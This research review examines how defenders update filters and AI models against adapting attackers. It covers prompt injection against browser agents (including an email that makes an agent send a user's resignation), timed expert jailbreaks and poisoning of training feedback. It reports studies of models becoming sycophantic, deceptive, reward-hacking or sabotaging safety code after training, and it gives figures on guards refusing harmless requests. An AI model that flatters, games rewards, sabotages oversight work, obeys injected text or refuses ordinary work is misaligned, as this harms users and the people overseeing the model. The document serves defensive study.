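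The system also depends heavily on its judge. If the judge misses a harmful action, the system creates no rule against it, just as Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector could not learn from jailbreaks it never flagged. Le and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can poison the memory of agents that learn from experience. Still, their results are better evidence for rapid updating than Peng and colleagues' results, because the attacker in their experiment could respond to the defence.

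### An attacker who sees only verdicts

An attacker can learn a lot from a yes or no. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) studied security-alert triage, in which a language model closes alerts that look harmless so that human analysts have fewer to read. In a simulated company network, the attacker could write text in certain fields of the records that the model reads. The attacker saw only whether the model had closed the alert, and could then try again. The model did not learn between attempts.

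Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model, closed 19 of the 46 attack cases before the attacker added anything. Of the other 27, the attacker got it to close 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded within eight attempts in 86% of cases. Some cases were therefore much harder than others, and extra attempts helped the attacker less and less.

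A fixed rule allowed the model to close an alert only if it was highly confident and the system's own risk score was not too high. This reduced the attacker's success rate within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. A stronger model, Gemini 4, closed 4 of 28 cases without added text and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts did not increase the attacker's success rate.

Canale also tested Gemini 4 in a pipeline where the riskiest alerts always go to analysts and one attack can raise several alerts. The attacker had four rounds of feedback and hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. It got the model to close two alerts, but the attacks behind them had each raised another alert that reached the analysts. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the test shows how a system's design can compensate for a model's mistakes without the model being retrained.

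### Whether the contests settle

Most of these contests slow down after a few rounds, but they do not all favour the same side. Attack success fell to 3.2% in *CoDeL*, while attacks in *NetGuise* still succeeded 43.5% of the time. This may be because an agent can learn a fairly general rule, to ignore instructions in the content it reads, whereas a traffic classifier has no such rule and relies on the same features that attackers can alter.

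Whether the attacker or the defender seems to be winning sometimes depends on the measure used. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other for three cycles. The attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average harmfulness of the answers it obtained, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

A contest can also level off because both sides have run out of the methods the experimenter gave them. Spammers, for example, moved their text into images, which a program limited to changing words could not have tried. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that real opponents would stop making progress.

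The budgets differ so much that the success rates are hard to compare between studies.

| Study | What the attacker could use | Attacker's limit | Who moved last before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A substitute model and earlier results | No queries; limits on added data and delay | Attacker |
| Rivas and Piplai | The classifier's decisions | A maximum change to each feature | Each side in turn |
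| Qi and colleagues | The guard's verdicts | 60 queries per request | Every pairing of saved versions |
| *FORK* | The guard's refusals | 5 attempts | Every pairing of saved versions |
| Peng and colleagues | Nothing about the updated guard | Attacks fixed in advance | Defender |
| Le and colleagues | The agent's responses | A fixed number of queries per request | Both adapt as they go |
| Canale | The model's verdicts | 8 attempts, or 4 against Gemini 4 | Attacker |

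A low success rate can still mean a high risk when attackers have many attempts. If the 1.3% success rate that Peng and colleagues reached applied independently to every attempt, an attacker with the 60 queries that Qi and colleagues allowed would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, as the triage experiment showed, but a single-attempt rate is still not enough to judge a defence against a persistent attacker.

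The experimenter also decides how often each side may update. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) gives the attacker two updates for each of the defender's, while *FORK* gives them one each. The theory of leaders and followers suggests that this ratio can affect the result. Because the experimenter sets the ratio, these experiments cannot show which side would adapt faster in practice.

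To convert rounds into time, the owner of a real system needs to know how long attackers take to adapt and how often the model is updated. Suppose a classifier, like the one that faced Rivas and Piplai's fourth attacker, is 92% accurate after each update and 45% accurate while a new evasion works. If new evasions work 25% of the time, its accuracy would average about 80%. If they work 92% of the time, it would average about 49%, even though every retraining restored accuracy to 92%.

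## Operating records of filters and agents in service

Companies that run filters and AI agents could use their logs to measure how quickly opponents adapt and how quickly fixes follow, but few publish either figure. The best public measurements are of phishing pages, which imitate banks or other well-known companies to steal visitors' passwords.

### Phishing pages and blocklists

Browsers check the addresses people visit against a blocklist of known phishing pages and show a warning when they find a match. Adding an address to the list is about the simplest update a defender can make, because it requires no model training, but it still comes too late for most victims.

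*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) timed each stage of phishing attacks on a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the real company's servers, so its logs record visits to those pages. From October 2018 to September 2019, the logs covered 404,628 phishing addresses and about 4.8 million visits by people the company could recognize as customers. The table gives average times.

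| Time relative to detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before | First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 hours 44 minutes before | First victim arrives |
| 0 | An anti-phishing organisation detects the page |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the page's success to 72% of its earlier level |
| 2 hours after | Success is down to 44% |
| 7 hours after | Success is below 10% |
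| 12 hours 26 minutes after | Last victim arrives |

The warnings therefore took almost 16 hours from the first victim's visit to reach their full effect, an exposure of about 74% in a campaign that lasted 21 hours. The exposure was worse when weighted by harm, because more than 60% of the people who lost control of their accounts had visited before anyone detected the page. The attackers seem to have needed only about an hour to go from testing a page to receiving their first victim.

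These averages describe a typical attack, but the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. One of these large attacks drew 49,627 customer visits in one day, and faster detection would have helped a great deal against it. The largest drew 145,306 visits over 259 days. Defenders had reported 41 of its addresses, so it lasted that long mainly for reasons other than a failure to notice it.

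Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, point out that the earlier data cover only PayPal. Over five months, they checked 286,237 reported phishing addresses that imitated more than 1,600 brands, repeating the checks every half hour. Half of the pages went offline within 5.5 hours, but the average page lasted 54 hours because some stayed up for weeks. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, listed only 18% of the addresses, after a median of 5.8 hours and an average of 4.5 days.

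The 5.5 hours can't be compared with the earlier 21, because Lee and colleagues start counting when a page appears in a shared industry feed. They treat the time before that as negligible and cite Oest and colleagues in support, but Oest and colleagues found that it lasted nearly nine hours and included most of the victims. Lee and colleagues also say that 84% of sites were down before Google detected them, though their wording varies. They may mean only that 84% of sites lasted less than the average delay of 4.5 days. A few very slow listings pushed that average up.

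In the same study, pages that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, while those that changed once lasted about two hours. Lee and colleagues conclude that the changes help pages survive. But someone who checks a page every half hour needs at least 50 hours to see 100 changes, so long-lived pages would show more changes even if changing gave them no protection.

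An Instagram-themed phishing campaign switched its destination addresses nine times in 24 hours, or about once every 2.7 hours, which is a better sign of how fast phishers can adapt. A blocklist with a median delay of 5.8 hours would usually have listed each address after the campaign had stopped using it.

### Late and selective labels in payment fraud

Phishers usually take a few days to turn a stolen password into money, which gives the company a second chance to stop them. In Oest and colleagues' data, at least 7.4% of the customers the company could identify as visitors to a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. The company used its records of these visits to protect tens of thousands of accounts in the meantime.

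If the account stays open, the next defence is a model that screens payments. Investigators check some of the model's alerts, often by contacting the customer, and label them within a day or so. To learn about its mistakes on the remaining payments, the bank mostly has to wait for customers to notice and dispute charges they did not make, which can take weeks.

A hypothetical bank's customers suffer 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, and its investigators can check 200 alerts, of which 150 turn out to be fraud. A new tactic that the model scores as harmless produces no alerts, so it is missing from the investigators' labels. Suppose half of customers' disputes arrive within two weeks and nearly all within eight. If the bank retrains on payments that are two weeks old and treats undisputed ones as harmless, it will teach the model that half of the fraud it missed was legitimate. If it waits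 eight weeks, the labels will be nearly right, but the newest examples will be two months old. If fraudsters need four weeks to find a new tactic, an eight-week cycle means an exposure of 67%, before adding time for training and testing.

The bank can make this choice less severe by leaving recent undisputed payments out of the training data instead of labeling them harmless. It should also not simply pool the two kinds of labels. Three-quarters of the checked alerts are fraud, compared with perhaps one in a thousand of all payments, so a model trained mostly on the alerts would represent ordinary customers inaccurately.

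### OpenAI's loop for a browser agent

For AI agents, companies have described their methods of updating in more detail than the results. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and in its agent mode a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Any web page or email it reads may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for such attacks before outsiders use them:

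1. A language model plays the attacker. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, in which attacks that succeed earn a reward and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones.
2. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of what it thought and did. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still work.
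4. Engineers use the same records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions it receives.

In December 2025 the company released an agent retrained in this way to all Atlas users, after the attacker found a new class of prompt injections. In the published demonstration, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

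OpenAI expects its own attacker to outpace outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to users. That reasoning can show how close a failed attack came and what stopped it, whereas an outsider usually learns only whether an attack worked, like the attacker in Canale's experiment with security alerts. The company also knows its own defences and can use a great deal of computing power.

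This head start could reduce exposure considerably. Rapid Response starts only after an attack succeeds, but a fix for an attack found internally can be finished before any opponent uses it. If outsiders find one attack a week on average and each takes four weeks to fix, exposure is 80%. If OpenAI has already fixed four-fifths of the attacks outsiders would find, they need five weeks on average to find one that works, and exposure falls to 4/9, or 44%. Exposure hardly changes if the internal attacker mostly finds attacks that nobody else would have thought of.

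The post gives no figures that would settle which of these is closer to the truth. It mentions attack strategies that were absent from OpenAI's human testing and from outside reports, which shows that the attacker can find new attacks, but not that it finds the same ones opponents do. The post doesn't report success rates before or after the update, the time from discovery to fix, or whether the new version became worse at following legitimate instructions.

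Some outside researchers doubt that the loop addresses the main problem. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic", and that agents need clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do. OpenAI agrees that a complete solution is unlikely, so they mostly disagree about whether lowering the risk is enough to justify giving an agent access to someone's email and bank account.

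### Success rates after further training

Seven months later, OpenAI published some success rates in *GPT-Red* (2026), which reports that the company has used automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The latest attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. One class of attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model at the time. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time.

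That last figure is favourable to GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red after GPT-Red had finished its own training, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. The tests did use situations that were new to both models, and the improvement on the older class of attacks is large. But a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often than one time in 2,000.

A model's results on one kind of attack are also weak evidence of how it will handle another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the same GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Separate classifiers screen such requests, so not all of the other 41% would have got through in the finished product. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, to check for regressions, and against its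 newest automated attackers.

GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published this result. OpenAI did not say in the post how long the weakness had been known.

Outside tests suggest that browser agents remained easy to attack in mid-2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 24 June that the security firm LayerX had tried one technique on six AI browsing tools, including Atlas, and that all six leaked data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem six days later, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents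 within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

Attackers may also be moving away from the methods that earlier versions were trained to resist. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering used to trick people, more than simple commands. It would be useful to know when this shift began and whether it followed a particular update.

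### How long safeguards withstand experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the closest thing to a public measure of adaptation time for language models. Its testers act as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they have tested.

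The expert effort they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. They broke the first system using a weakness that was already public, but the second required a new attack, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer. This subject was one of the best defended, and Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that less protected kinds of request may take about 10 minutes. He also says that the latest models from different companies range from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, so the differences seem to come from how much work each company puts into its safeguards.

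AISI does not report how long the companies took to repair these weaknesses, so it is hard to judge how much the improvement matters. The table applies the exposure formula to a few hypothetical repair times and treats each hour of expert effort as one hour of elapsed time.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Exposure if repair takes a week | If it takes a day | If it takes 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
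| 7 hours | 96% | 77% | 50% |

With weekly repairs, making the system 40 times as hard to break barely changes the share of time a determined expert could have a working jailbreak, but it greatly reduces the number of people who could find one. If most opponents needed 70 hours, ten times as long as AISI's testers, they could have a working jailbreak 71% of the time with weekly repairs and 26% with daily ones.

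Automation could remove some of that protection. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A less skilled attacker with such a tool might not need seven hours of an expert's time.

When anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot recall the copies people already have, so a jailbreak found for that model keeps working on those copies.

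GPT-5.5 is a rare case in which both an expert attack and the response to it are partly public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* says the model was released "with our strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's team took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the public record doesn't show whether the updates worked.

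In an earlier test of ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI product that acts for its users, sixteen security researchers found seven universal exploits in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. Fixing only the first would not have secured the system.

### Which attacks enter the record

A company chooses when to describe its defences, and naturally does so when it has an improvement to announce. OpenAI's post on Atlas accompanied an update that users already had, and most of the figures in its later post show a new model outperforming older ones. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose repair times. If a company said its fixes usually take three weeks, attackers would know how long a new method would stay useful.

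Independent researchers have the opposite bias, because a successful attack makes a better story than a failed one. The four teams that succeeded in July may have been four out of five or four out of fifty. AISI's results are more informative here because its claim covers every system it tested.

Even a company that published all its repair times would probably look faster than it is. Suppose opponents find ten evasions. The company fixes eight of them three days after their first use, and the other two have been working unnoticed for 100 days. The company's records show an average update cycle of three days, but the average over all ten is already more than 22 days and still rising. The phishing figures have the same bias. A page could enter Oest and colleagues' data only if its address matched one that somebody had reported, so their nine-hour average delay covers only pages that defenders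 eventually found.

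## What fast updates have broken

A few companies have had to explain publicly how one of their updates went wrong. Experiments on retraining and these companies' accounts show several ways an update can do harm that no adversary intended. They also show which of those harms a test would have revealed, and how long the test would have taken.

### A crash on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on companies' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a small configuration update for the Windows version. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's preliminary review (2024), but it crashed Windows. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, all of which had been online at some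 point in the 78 minutes after the release. Airlines, banks and healthcare providers were still dealing with the disruption days later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two routes by which Falcon receives updates. New versions of the software, including its machine-learning models, go through functional tests, stress tests and a Microsoft certification programme. Rules for recognizing new attack behaviour go straight from the cloud to customers' machines, so that the company can respond to new threats without a software release. The faulty update took this faster route, so no AI model caused the outage. But owners of small guard classifiers also retrain them to respond quickly to new threats, and they could make the same mistake as CrowdStrike.

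The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, although the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted anything in the last field. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific match in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

All of CrowdStrike's checks missed the fault. Its 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, and its developers had written the validator for new rules on the assumption that 21 values would arrive. Earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but none had used the 21st field, so their success was weak evidence that the next one would be safe. The Stack criticized the company for relying on the validator instead of trying new rules on real machines. A trial on a single Windows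 computer would probably have revealed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows sent Falcon a common type of notification.

The update was collecting information, not blocking an attack in progress, so delaying it an hour for such a trial would have meant only an hour without some new data. Recovery took much longer. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

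The company fixed the mismatch and added a check on the number of fields, which went into use on 27 July. It also began testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages, pausing after each stage to look for crashes or a sudden rise in false positives. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these updates. If the faulty rule had first gone to 1% of the machines it reached, about 85,000 would have crashed, which would still have been a serious incident.

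### An update that users liked

An update can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

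OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

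Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The trial with users was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training the model. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and such tests can miss an update that harms ordinary users.

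OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond quickly partly because it still had the old version and knew it was acceptable. But for several days the model had been giving advice in a way that OpenAI's own rules discouraged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

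The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early. A sycophancy test on the final, combined model would probably have caught the problem. Users would have had the old version for a few more days, but they were happy enough with it and no opponent was exploiting it.

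### Side effects of further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Owners use it to prepare a language model for a new task or attack, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues sent models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of its answers in the most harmful grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless examples did less damage but matter more for routine updates, which aren't meant to weaken the model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, a small Llama 2 model's share of answers in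 the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But an owner can still send the same few hundred requests to each new version in much less than a day, and a drop of this size would be obvious.

That test would miss some side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

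A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

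The misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them. A misaligned model could therefore score well on a regression test of jailbreaks and forbidden requests.

Betley and colleagues returned to the subject in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), which reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates could be higher or lower in the models companies run today.

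Something similar to deliberately training a model on flawed code can happen by accident during normal training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more willing to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

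Standard safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. This matters for browser agents that companies retrain against prompt injection, because their most harmful mistakes are actions.

Both kinds of misalignment have partial remedies. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, which fits the finding about code for a security class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's behaviour with a few hundred examples of good answers. They also found a pattern in its internal activity that indicated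 the misalignment, which might help owners notice it earlier. Repair is therefore fairly quick once somebody has found the problem, and most of the delay would come from testing widely enough to find it.

### Training on what opponents send

The ratings that made GPT-4o sycophantic came from ordinary users. Adversaries can deliberately submit feedback to change a model's behavior, as spammers did with false reports to Gmail.

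The broader of Nelson and colleagues' two attacks on SpamBayes made legitimate mail look suspicious and needed only 1% of the training messages. The attacker's messages were spam and were correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that tests each new message's effect before the filter learns from it. The owner trains small filters with and without the message and compares how well they sort mail whose correct labels are known. If the message makes the results noticeably worse, the owner leaves it out. In the experiments, this removed every message from the broad attack and kept all the ordinary spam. It did not work against the attack on particular future emails, because the owner can't measure the effect on an email that hasn't arrived yet.

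This check would add little time to most update cycles. At one second per message, checking 10,000 new messages would take less than three hours. It would take far longer for a large language model, where even a small training run can take hours, so an owner would have to test examples in batches.

### Blocking harmless requests

An update that completely stops a new attack can also block harmless requests. Many jailbreaks put a harmful request into a form that harmless users also choose, such as a story or a translation exercise. A guard classifier trained only on the attacks may learn to block stories. The guard in *DARWIN* raised many more false alarms when its training included no harmless prompts.

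Adding an instruction to a model's prompt requires no training and is about the fastest way to respond to a new attack, but even this can make the model refuse safe requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest* (2023), many of them containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. A Llama 2 model refused 38% of the prompts outright with its standard safety instructions and 14% without them.

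Careful training can limit how often guard classifiers refuse harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that an early set resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless requests. An improved set reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

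A small increase in the refusal rate can still affect many people. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, the classifiers would stop 816 attempts that would otherwise have worked and refuse 38,000 more harmless requests, or about 47 for each jailbreak stopped. That may be worthwhile if the attackers want help with biological weapons, but not if they want rude jokes.

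Before releasing an update, owners can measure how many more harmless requests it refuses by running the old and new versions on recent ones. The sample has to include harmless requests that resemble the new attack. If the attack is disguised as fiction, for example, a guard that blocks all stories might barely change the overall refusal rate but be useless to novelists.

### What longer testing costs

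Most of these tests take hours, but collecting suitable cases and reading the answers can take days. The effect on exposure depends on how quickly the owner already updates the model. The table shows the effect of adding two days of testing to three update cycles.

| Adaptation time | Update cycle | Exposure | Exposure with two more days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12 weeks | 92% | 92% |
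| 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 25% | 28% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 9% | 23% |

An owner who takes 12 weeks to respond gains almost nothing by skipping the tests. For an owner who responds in a day, running them would more than double the share of time that a working evasion is in circulation, so the argument for skipping them is much stronger.

Owners who update their models quickly also release more often, and each release is another chance to break something. If 1% of releases contain a serious fault, a company that releases every week has a 41% chance of at least one in a year. Tests that catch three-quarters of the faults would reduce that to 12%. The right amount of testing depends on how the harm from a bad release compares with the harm from a few more days of a known attack. Neither the CrowdStrike update nor the GPT-4o update was a response to an attack in progress, so delaying them for testing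 would have been well worth it.

### Who controls the updates

Tests before release protect customers only if the supplier shares their interests and keeps control of its own systems. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in its regular updates. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected updates. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a customer who tested the update for a few days would probably have seen nothing wrong.

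A supplier can also openly use updates to limit what a product does, and this became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal.

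Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum supporting the decision cited Anthropic's power to "alter system guardrails and model weights". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told the court that it has no "kill switch", that it cannot see or control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them before deploying them.

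On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The relevant law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority read this as requiring no bad motive, and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

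The majority answered the "kill switch" argument by saying that even if Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon has already installed, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had raised the same point in May, saying that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A customer can protect itself from a supplier's changes by refusing updates, but its model then goes out of date while its opponents adapt.

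Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for intentional and deceptive subversion, not for a contractor that openly enforces its contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licensing terms into security risks. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* sides with the government, arguing that a supplier's power to alter or withhold critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

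The majority's reasoning about updates would also apply to suppliers that accept every lawful use, because they too can change a model's behaviour with the next version. Anthropic's stated restrictions gave the Pentagon a more specific reason to expect refusals. But the restrictions were known in advance, and the public accounts of the ruling describe no case of the company using an update to disable something the Pentagon relied on. Testing each version could have shown which military tasks it refused, though not how it would respond in situations nobody had thought to test. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude altogether instead of examining every use, because examining them would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

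The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on 27 August, in a case about a parallel designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim" and finds that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with that decision under the narrower law.

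On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

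## Monitoring and update regimes that would meet the two requirements

The owner of a model that faces adversaries has to fix evasions quickly without breaking what already works. It helps to decide before an attack what prompts an update, which parts may change quickly, what the model may do until there is a fix, and who can order each step.

### What prompts an update

An owner can update on a schedule, in response to alarms, continuously, or in anticipation of attacks.

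Retraining on a fixed schedule suits a model whose data change slowly and whose labels arrive after a predictable delay. Correct labels every two months kept Piet and colleagues' guard classifier accurate, partly because the jailbreaks it faced were old and could not adapt to it. A schedule also makes testing easy to plan. But opponents can learn the dates and save their best evasions for just after the training data cut-off. If a company releases a version every 30 days and stops collecting training data 10 days before each release, an evasion that first appears just before the cut-off lasts about 10 days, while one that appears just after it lasts about 40. Varying the dates would make it harder for opponents to time their evasions this way.

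An owner who updates a model only after an alarm avoids unnecessary updates and, with a good alarm, can start work within hours. But adversaries can avoid triggering the alarm by imitating harmless cases, or trigger it on purpose. If each alarm leads a team to label 1,000 cases and the team can label 80 a day, one false alarm takes 12.5 working days. The team should therefore reserve some labelling capacity for random audits, whatever the alarms show. Testing also suffers, because the work arrives without notice and the team is under pressure to skip steps.

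A model that learns continuously from new cases can follow fast changes if correct answers arrive quickly and opponents can't influence them. If opponents can, it is the easiest kind of model to poison, since nobody checks the new examples before they take effect. Continuous learning also leaves no stable version to test. If a full evaluation takes three days and the model changes every hour, the model will have changed 72 times by the time the results arrive. According to Healthcare Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorized any "adaptive" AI medical devices, meaning ones that keep learning in use, by November 2024. An owner can keep much of the benefit by letting a copy of the model learn out of service and releasing a saved version whenever one passes the tests, which is in effect an update schedule with short intervals.

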